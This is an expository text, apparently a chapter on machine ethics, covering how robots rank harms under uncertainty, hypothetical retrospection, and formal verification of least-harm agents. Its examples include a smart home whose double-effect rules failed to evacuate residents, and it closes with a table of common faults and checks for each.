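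The robot must also estimate the probabilities. A simulator can do this by running the same action many times with small random changes, but it may miss rare events. If an engine used all 30 of its half-second simulations to test braking, and the true chance of failure were 1%, no failure would appear in about 74% of such batches. The engine would then treat braking as safe. Its computing speed would in effect determine how likely a failure must be before the engine takes it into account, even though nobody chose that threshold.

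### Why a strict priority for life lets tiny risks decide

A programmer may want a lexicographic order in which no number of broken arms outweighs a death. When outcomes are certain, broken arms can still decide between plans, because many plans cause the same number of deaths, usually none. When the robot compares probabilities of death instead, exact ties are rare, so broken arms almost never affect the choice. Pushing the patient has no chance of killing her and braking has one chance in a billion, so the robot pushes, and it would also break a thousand arms to avoid that risk.

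The lesser classes of harm then rarely affect a decision. Delivering lunch is slightly more likely to cause a fatal fall than staying in the cupboard, so the robot stays in the cupboard unless the patients' hunger carries a higher risk of death than the delivery.

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith raised this problem for theories that forbid some acts absolutely, such as intentionally killing an innocent person. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can save them only by shooting him. We don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If any chance that he is innocent rules out shooting, we must let the ten die even when he almost certainly means to kill them. In 2010 Michael Huemer extended the argument to any view that gives one kind of value strict priority over another.

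An obvious repair is to set a threshold, such as allowing us to shoot the skier if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%. But suppose two skiers, each with a 6% chance of being innocent, are above two different groups of people. The threshold permits each shooting on its own. If we shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is about 12%, so the threshold forbids the two acts together.

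The same thing happens when robots repeat an action many times. If the limit is one in a million and each delivery has half that risk of killing someone, every delivery is permitted, but a fleet that makes ten million deliveries would kill five people on average.

If the programmer applied the limit to everything the robot does in its lifetime, a robot that had used up its allowance on lunches would have to refuse the smallest further risk, even to prevent a certain injury. The programmer would also have to decide whether the allowance applies to each robot or to the whole fleet.

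Letting the limit rise with the benefits at stake would avoid some of these results. But Kolker, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) that this could soon become an elaborate form of utilitarianism, which the absolute rule was supposed to avoid.

Another idea is to ignore small differences in risk instead of small risks. Suppose two plans tie on deaths if their chances of causing one differ by less than one percentage point, and broken arms then decide:

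| Plan | Chance of a death | Broken arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0 |

Plan 2 beats plan 1, and plan 3 beats plan 2, because in each pair the risks of death count as tied and the winning plan breaks fewer arms. But plan 1 beats plan 3, because their risks of death differ by more than one point. The robot therefore has no best plan. A fixed threshold like the one on the NAO avoids this cycle. With a limit of 1% on the risk of death, plans 1 and 2 count as safe and plan 3 does not, so the robot takes plan 2. However, a fixed threshold does not prevent small risks from adding up.

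Finally, the programmer can replace the strict priority with a large but finite weight. If a death counts as much as 1,000 broken arms, the robot grabs the brake whenever the chance of failure is below 0.1%. Expected harm also adds up correctly over repeated actions. However, 1,001 certain broken arms then count as worse than a death.

The smallest weights that imitate a lexicographic order can be too small when outcomes are uncertain. On a ward where at most ten arms could break, giving death a weight of 11 and a broken arm a weight of 1 is enough to rank one certain death as worse than all ten breaks. But a robot using those weights would accept up to a 9% chance of killing a patient to save her from a broken arm. Programmers who choose weights by counting harms should also check what risks those weights permit.

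### Hypothetical retrospection

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different way to judge risky decisions, called hypothetical retrospection. We imagine each way a decision could turn out, and ask whether someone looking back from that outcome could fault the decision, given what was known at the time. Suppose you can either have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. Someone looking back could fault you for taking the apple, since you gave up an even chance of something far better, but not for tossing the coin, even if you lost.

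Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into a program:

1. List the possible outcomes of each action, with their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, start with the argument that the action was acceptable.
3. Let an outcome of another action defeat that argument if two things are true: the other outcome was better, and the other action had the better prospects beforehand. For a scale of utility, "better prospects" means a higher expected value. For a rule such as "do not kill", it means a lower probability of breaking the rule.
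4. Add up the probabilities of an action's undefeated outcomes. The total is its acceptability, and the program selects the action with the most.

The test case is an automated university library. The night before an exam, a student who has only just started revising searches for something to read. The system has data showing that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending it would use their data without permission, and there is a 5% chance that they would find out. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it, and using it raises the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. The recommendation therefore raises the student's overall chance of passing from 30% to 54%.

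| What counts | Expected value: recommend | Expected value: say nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing (1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing (1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | say nothing |
| Others finding out, in a higher class than passing | not on one scale | not on one scale | say nothing |
| Passing (1), with a rule against misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | say nothing |

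In the first three rows, the procedure selects the action with the higher expected value, as it always will when there is only one scale and no tie. Nothing can defeat the action with the highest expected value, because no other action had better prospects, and that action defeats at least one outcome of every other action. The procedure therefore explains these choices but does not change them.

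In the last row, recommending the book is certain to break the rule, so all its outcomes are defeated and its acceptability is 0. Saying nothing has an acceptability of 0.3, because the argument for it fails whenever the student fails the exam. The printed algorithm would give saying nothing an acceptability of 1 instead, because the algorithm cancels two objections that point in opposite directions, but the system says nothing with either value.

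Applied to the rolling trolley, with a 2% chance that the brake fails, the procedure gives:

| What the robot's program includes | Acceptability of pushing | Acceptability of braking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale (arm 20, death 400) | 0 | 1 | brake |
| The same scale and the rule "do not kill" | 0 | 0.98 | brake |
| Death in a higher class than broken arms | 1 | 0.98 | push |

The last row restores the strict priority. However reliable the brake is, its acceptability stays just below 1 and the robot breaks the patient's arm. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that their program puts a higher class first, no matter how remote the probability, and would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a minute chance of the holiday.

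Without classes, a different problem arises because acceptability measures the likelihood of an objection but not its seriousness. Suppose a robot has two rules, "do not kill" and "do not lie", and must choose between a certain lie and an action with a 99% chance of killing someone. The lie has an acceptability of 0, since it certainly breaks a rule that the other action keeps. The dangerous action has an acceptability of 0.01, the probability that nobody dies, so the program selects it.

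The program also accepts estimates in words, which it converts to ranges taken from a study of intelligence reports. "Almost certainly not", for example, means 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. If an engineer describes the chance of brake failure that way, it could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. The robot should brake if the chance is 2% but push if it is 12%, because pushing has the lower expected harm once the chance exceeds 5%.

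### Retrospection over whole plans

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by the same group, extends the procedure to plans with several steps and lets the people responsible for a system rank its moral theories. A lower-ranked theory's objection to a plan no longer counts if a higher-ranked theory favours that plan. With killing ranked above lying, the robot in the last example would tell the lie, even if the other action had only one chance in a billion of killing someone.

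The paper's test case shows the same effect. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery. He can wait or take insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may then die. In the simulation, the delivery is 200 minutes away. In each ten-minute step, Hal has a 60% chance of dying without insulin and Carla a 10% chance.

| Ranking | Selected plan |
|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally | take the insulin |
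| Hal's welfare first | take the insulin |
| Carla's welfare first | wait |
| Both equal, with an equal rule against stealing | take the insulin |
| Hal's welfare and a rule against stealing without compensation rank equally, above Carla's welfare | take the insulin and leave as much money as possible |

Under a strict ranking that puts Hal first, any chance of saving him justifies the risk to Carla, while a ranking that puts Carla first permits no risk to her, so Hal must wait. By the published figures, taking the insulin raises Hal's expected welfare by 1.28 and lowers Carla's by 1.10, so the choice is fairly close. But each ranking would still give the same answer if either figure were a thousand times smaller.

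Equal ranking avoids this, but someone could still object to the selected plan, since Hal may take the insulin and die anyway. The paper treats a remaining objection as a sign of a real dilemma, and its method selects the plan least likely to face a justified objection. An earlier approach by Svegliato and colleagues requires every plan to satisfy a moral principle, so it may return no plan.

The insulin problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner solves each version in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. However, the procedure compares all the ways a plan can turn out, and their number may grow exponentially with the plan's length. The paper recommends the procedure for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A robot that has half a second to stop someone from falling into a hole would need a faster method.

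## Checking that the agent picks the least harmful option

Running an agent on a few cases shows only how it behaves in those cases. A model checker tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run. If the property fails, the checker returns a *counterexample*, a run in which the agent breaks it, so the programmer can see what went wrong.

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues did much of the work on checking least-harm agents, using their own model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). As *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains, AJPF checks the agent's operational code before the agent runs it, so the check doesn't slow the agent down. Real sensors could produce endlessly many different inputs, so the programmer replaces them with a small artificial environment that supplies every relevant combination.

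Given a ranking of harms and the agent's beliefs about its options, a proof can establish that the agent never takes an option when it believes a less harmful one is available. The proof does not show that the ranking is sensible or that the beliefs are true.

### Every order of success and failure

In 2013 Dennis and colleagues checked Ethan, their language for unmanned aircraft, on the case of the erratic intruder. The four concerns there are breaking the rule about turning right (φ₁), breaking the 500-foot rule (φ₂), hitting something on the ground (φ₃) and hitting an aircraft (φ₄). They proved one property for each concern. For φ₃ it is:

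□ ( B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]) )

The box means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The formula means that whenever the agent has chosen a plan it believes may hit something on the ground, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried may hit something on the ground or an aircraft. The other three properties have the same form, and each lists its own concern and the ones after it.

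The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail, so it covered every order in which the agent might try its plans. This required only 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property on a desktop computer.

These four properties still leave room for a wrong choice. Suppose the left turn has failed, so that the agent can return to base, which risks φ₄, or make an emergency landing, which risks φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄. Returning to base is clearly better. But if the agent chose the landing, all four properties would hold, because the untried plan risks φ₄ and φ₄ is on every list. To exclude that mistake, a programmer could add:

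□ ( B selected(emergency_landing) → B already_tried(return_to_base) )

Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of a similar kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

Because the properties name the concerns instead of their ranks, checking them can also reveal a mistake in the ranking. If someone reversed the ranks, the agent would return to base before trying a left turn. The property for φ₄ would then fail, because the untried left turn does not risk hitting an aircraft. A property stated in ranks, such as "no untried plan has a lower worst rank", would still hold, because the agent would be following the reversed ranks correctly.

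The 2013 paper describes this verification as preliminary. The researchers had to add beliefs and rules to the agent just to express the properties they wanted to check, and extra beliefs can change what a BDI agent does. They also left open how well the method scales.

For the 2016 article on the same agent, Dennis describes in her slides three ways of setting up the search:

- Leave the plans unnamed, try every combination of violated concerns, and check that the agent selects the least unethical plan.
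- Fix the plans and their consequences, vary which plans are available, and check particular choices, such as landing on a road only if no field is free.
- Fix the plans and their consequences, and vary whether they succeed, as in the intruder case.

The unnamed plans test the comparison itself in any situation, while the fixed plans test whether the ranking gives acceptable results in a situation people can picture. Dennis and Fisher describe an emergency landing with four possible sites: an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people. There are 15 combinations in which at least one site is available. Under their ranking, the aircraft should land in the empty field in eight of these, on the road or near the power lines in six, and among people in one, when no other site is available.

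In two of the six, both the road and the power lines are available. This version gives both only the label "do not damage property", so the agent has no ethical reason to prefer either. In the 2013 version, the labels were more detailed and the agent preferred the road. Both versions would pass a check that the agent picks a least harmful plan, although the coarser labels omit a distinction that the designers once thought important.

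### Four abstract actions and one grid

For the consequence engine, which simulates each action and filters out the more harmful ones, Dennis and colleagues removed the robot and its surroundings altogether. They gave the engine four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. Each could come with any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, a robot in the hole, a human in a collision and a robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four. In simplified notation, one of the properties they proved is:

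```
always (
  selected(a1) and outcome(a1, human_in_hole)
  -> outcome(a2, human_in_hole)
     and outcome(a3, human_in_hole)
     and outcome(a4, human_in_hole) )
```

The engine must permit an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same outcome for every other action. A similar property covers harm to the robot. The engine permits an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative also puts the robot in the hole, puts the human in the hole, or involves the human in a collision.

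This proof covers only situations the environment can produce, in which each action involves at most one human collision. A collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, so the fall always counts as worse. With three bystanders in the way, the collisions would total 12 and the engine would let the man fall, as described earlier. The property would then be false, but the checker never examines this case because it cannot occur in the environment.

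The same engine also controlled the robot in the five-by-five grid. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that both humans always stayed out of the hole, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and the second human. Dennis and colleagues therefore weakened the property and proved, for each human, that if the robot believes the human is in danger and within safe reach, the human never falls in.

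The paper prints that property as

□ ( danger ∧ path ) → □ ¬ fallen

where the brackets close before the arrow. Read strictly, it concerns only runs in which the human is in danger and within reach at every moment. The robot can't tell that anyone is in danger until someone has moved, so no run meets that condition, and the formula would be true whatever the robot did. The authors presumably checked the version they meant. Programmers can catch this kind of empty success by asking the model checker for a run in which the condition is met.

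To find out how often the humans fell, Dennis and colleagues exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The probability of falling was 0 for the first human and 0.71875 (23/32) for the second, which is the 72% reported earlier. The second human fell this often because the robot's opening move was to the far corner. They add that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally distant safe squares. So although the engine was proved to always permit the least harmful action, the robot it controlled failed to save the second human in most runs.

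Dennis and Fisher describe a third proof, for the walking robot that follows Asimov's laws. The environment offered two or three tasks and, for each pair, indicated which was better under a given law or that they were equal. Three tasks and three laws give nine comparisons with three possible results each, so up to 19,683 combinations. AJPF verified that if the robot selected a task that violated the third law, every other task violated the first or the second. By this account, the environment supplied the comparisons, so the proof does not cover the code that derives them from distances. That code is where the printed definition of the robot's threshold is reversed.

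### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher's best argument for further checks is the smart home described earlier, which they helped to build. It can switch on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. A few causal rules describe what follows:

```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
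people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
danger_in_house    := fire
```

As before, people's safety has a value of 10 and having the lights on has a value of −1, because it uses electricity. The published example assigns only these two values. It omits the −1 that Dennis's slides give to leaving the house, so the failure does not depend on that value.

At night, with a fire in the house, the home ought to do both things. The lights let people see, so they can leave, and then they are safe. The total value is 9. But this home follows the doctrine of double effect, which its designers wrote as five conditions. The table applies them to switching on the lights and evacuating. The second column uses the published model, and the other two change it:

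| Condition | As published | Cost moved to "electricity used" | Cost moved, and safety intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | pass | pass | pass |
| No intended consequence is bad | fail | pass | pass |
| Some intended consequence is good | fail | fail | pass |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | fail | pass | pass |
| The total value is positive | pass (9) | pass (9) | pass (9) |

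Dennis and Fisher single out the condition about means. The program tests whether the lights are a means by checking the case where they are off and everything else is unchanged. In that case people can't see, can't leave and aren't safe, so the lights are a cause of their safety. Because the lights have a negative value, the condition forbids the home from using them. The designers had not noticed that a cost of 1 for electricity would have this effect.

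In the published model, two more conditions fail. Having the lights on is an intended consequence and has a negative value. The intended consequence of evacuating is that people leave, which has no value, so none of the intended consequences is good. If a programmer corrected only the problem with means, the home would still not evacuate people.

The other three options also fail, because the total has to be positive. Switching on the lights alone totals −1. Attempting an evacuation in the dark achieves nothing and totals 0, and doing neither also totals 0. The rule therefore permits none of the options, so Juno, the program that runs these rules, falls back on its default action, "do nothing", which leaves people in the fire.

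Dennis and colleagues stated in 2021 that Juno's ethical rules permit any action it takes other than doing nothing. This is true even of a home that does nothing and leaves its residents in a fire, because the statement doesn't cover doing nothing.

An ordinary test, such as switching on a lamp on a dark evening, would have exposed the fault sooner. The lights are also a means of seeing, so this home could never switch them on.

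### Two ways to repair the encoding

The designers could not agree on a remedy at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights then have no value of their own, and electricity use has a cost of 1 and is not a means to anything. The third column of the table shows this change. An illustration in the 2021 paper had already attached the cost to "electricity consumed".

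The other remedy is to change the values with the context, as the 2021 paper proposes. Each context has a condition, called its *guard formula*, and an update to the values. In each cycle, Juno does the following:

1. It collects facts from its surroundings.
2. It returns to a default set of values.
3. It applies the updates of every context whose guard is true.
4. It passes the resulting values to the ethical reasoner, which returns the permitted actions.

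During the day, for example, the update adds the fact that people can see. At night, when people are asleep, it sets the value of seeing to 0 and makes waking people a small harm. In a fire, it removes the small penalty for leaving the house.

Two contexts can apply at once. If the night update set the value of leaving the house to −5 and the fire update set it to 0, the value during a fire at night would depend on which update came last. Juno therefore requires any two updates whose guards can be true together to agree on every value they both set. A programmer can check this before anyone installs the system.

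With contexts in place, Dennis and colleagues proved the following property:

□ ( B(fire) → ◇ D(evacuate) )

The diamond means "eventually" and D means that the agent has attempted the action. The property is therefore that whenever the home believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The checker tried every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them. The property held for a version of the home that maximises total value and for a Kantian version that does not treat people only as means. The home that refused to evacuate had similar rules and values but followed the doctrine of double effect, so proving the property for one decision rule does not establish it for another.

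The property is weaker than it sounds. It sets no deadline, and an evacuation attempt in the dark satisfies it even if nobody can find the door. It also applies only when the agent believes there is a fire. Juno treats any fact it does not hold as false, so if the smoke detector is broken during a fire, the fire context stays off and the proof still holds.

Moving the cost of electricity is the better repair for the home that follows double effect. A fire update that set the value of the lights to 0 would remove the same two failures, but only in fires. If carbon monoxide leaked at night, the home would refuse again unless someone had written a context for that too. Contexts suit values that actually change, such as the value of being able to see at three in the morning.

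### What to prove, and who approves it

Dennis's slides from 2021 and 2023 list three kinds of property to check:

1. *Correct choice.* The agent always selects the option that is least bad according to its own theory and values. The proofs for Ethan and the consequence engine are mostly of this kind.
2. *Sanity checks.* The agent meets overriding demands of safety and law, whatever its values. "Evacuate in a fire" is an example.
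3. *Scenario probing.* In a particular case where people agree on the answer, such as an empty field beside a busy one, the agent gives that answer.

In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher reduce these to two. The first is whether the programmers have implemented the theory correctly. The second is whether they have identified the right ethical rules, which they test on scenarios that may be detailed or as general as "there is a fire". Engineers similarly distinguish verification, which checks whether they built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the correct system.

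Dennis and Fisher argue that a least-harm agent needs these checks even when its ranking is explicit. In the smart home example, even the experts who wrote the values did not notice that the lights would prevent an evacuation. Dennis and Fisher use the example to answer the view that such an agent is correct by construction because the people affected can read and approve the ranking.

That shows that approving the values is not enough. Approval is still useful, because somebody also has to supply properties such as "evacuate in a fire", and the residents are well placed to do so. They can probably judge what the home should do in a fire more reliably than what a lit lamp is worth. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without formal training can compare them with what they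 wanted.

Approval also becomes out of date if residents change the home's values after installation, for example because they have changed their minds about children's screen time. Trial and error is a poor way to test such a change when safety is at stake, and the law may limit what the residents can choose. Dennis and Fisher therefore imagine a system that rechecks itself against standard scenarios after every change and warns the user if its new values produce unusual answers.

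### Newer checks and benchmarks

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, published a small C program that counts an action's violations of specified properties at each priority level and compares actions from the highest level down. If two actions have the same counts at every level, the program reports that its ethical model does not determine the answer, whereas many older systems would take the first option listed. A person can then decide, or add a property that separates the two. Drechsler and Plump want developers to use such properties both while an AI system is learning and afterwards.

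Their program also allows strict rules, which take precedence over every priority. In their illustrative table, protecting life has the highest priority, 100, but non-discrimination is a strict rule. Suppose a robot must decide which of two wards to evacuate first, and choosing by the patients' ages would save a life that would be lost if it drew lots. If the programmer counts the use of age as discrimination, the robot draws lots. Someone reading "protection of life: 100" at the top of the table could easily miss this, but testing a scenario with those two options would reveal it.

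Drechsler and Plump describe two other recent projects. Priya and Rao combined obligations with claims about time in one logic, and used automated theorem proving to check the fairness and explainability of systems that predict reoffending and assess loans. Ghosh and Smith used model checking on an unmanned aircraft whose actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and included changes of context and several agents. All such guarantees depend on the chosen specification and model of the world. For instance, if a program classifies misleading emotional pressure as harmless, a formally correct choice can still manipulate someone.

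Some faults are visible in the rules without running the agent. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, convert a set of rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which statements are places and rules are the links between them. They then search it for four structural errors:

- *Incompleteness:* a rule has a condition that no other rule or fact can supply, or a conclusion that nothing uses.
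- *Inconsistency:* the rules lead to both a statement and its negation.
- *Circularity:* a rule's conclusion leads back to its own condition.
- *Redundancy:* one rule repeats another, or covers everything the other does.

A search for incompleteness should find the mismatched labels in the 2017 code for double effect. Checking for circularity needs more care in ASP, because programmers sometimes deliberately use loops through "not" to create alternatives.

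Benchmarks would let people compare systems on the same cases. Bjørgen and colleagues proposed moral dilemmas for this purpose in 2018, but Dennis still listed benchmarking among the open questions in 2023. Benchmarking is difficult mainly because many dilemmas have no agreed answer, and small changes in wording alter people's answers. A benchmark with an explicit ordering of harms, such as the one in *MoralityGym*, partly avoids this problem because a tester can check whether an agent followed the ordering without deciding whether the ordering is right.

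### Six faults and how they show

A proof of correct choice can expose a reversed scale if the property names the harms. It takes the options, labels and predictions as given, so it cannot expose mistakes in those. The table lists six common faults, with a simple check for each:

| Fault | How it shows | A check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed scale | The agent picks the gravest harm and logs it as the least harmful choice | Offer one option with only the mildest harm and one with only the gravest |
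| Missing option | Every listed option harms someone, but an experienced operator can think of one that doesn't | Ask operators to review the list of options whenever the agent has chosen a harm |
| Missing harm | The agent takes a quick option and logs no violation, or ties two options that people judge very differently | Ask someone who has not seen the labels to write down what each option could damage, then compare |
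| Wrong prediction | The logged predictions differ from what happened | Compare predictions with outcomes in trials, including trials with faulty sensors |
| Empty result | The agent stands still in an emergency, or falls back on a default | Check that the rule permits at least one action in every state |
| Tie | The choice changes when someone reorders the plans in the file | Shuffle the options, run the case again, and print every option that ties for best |
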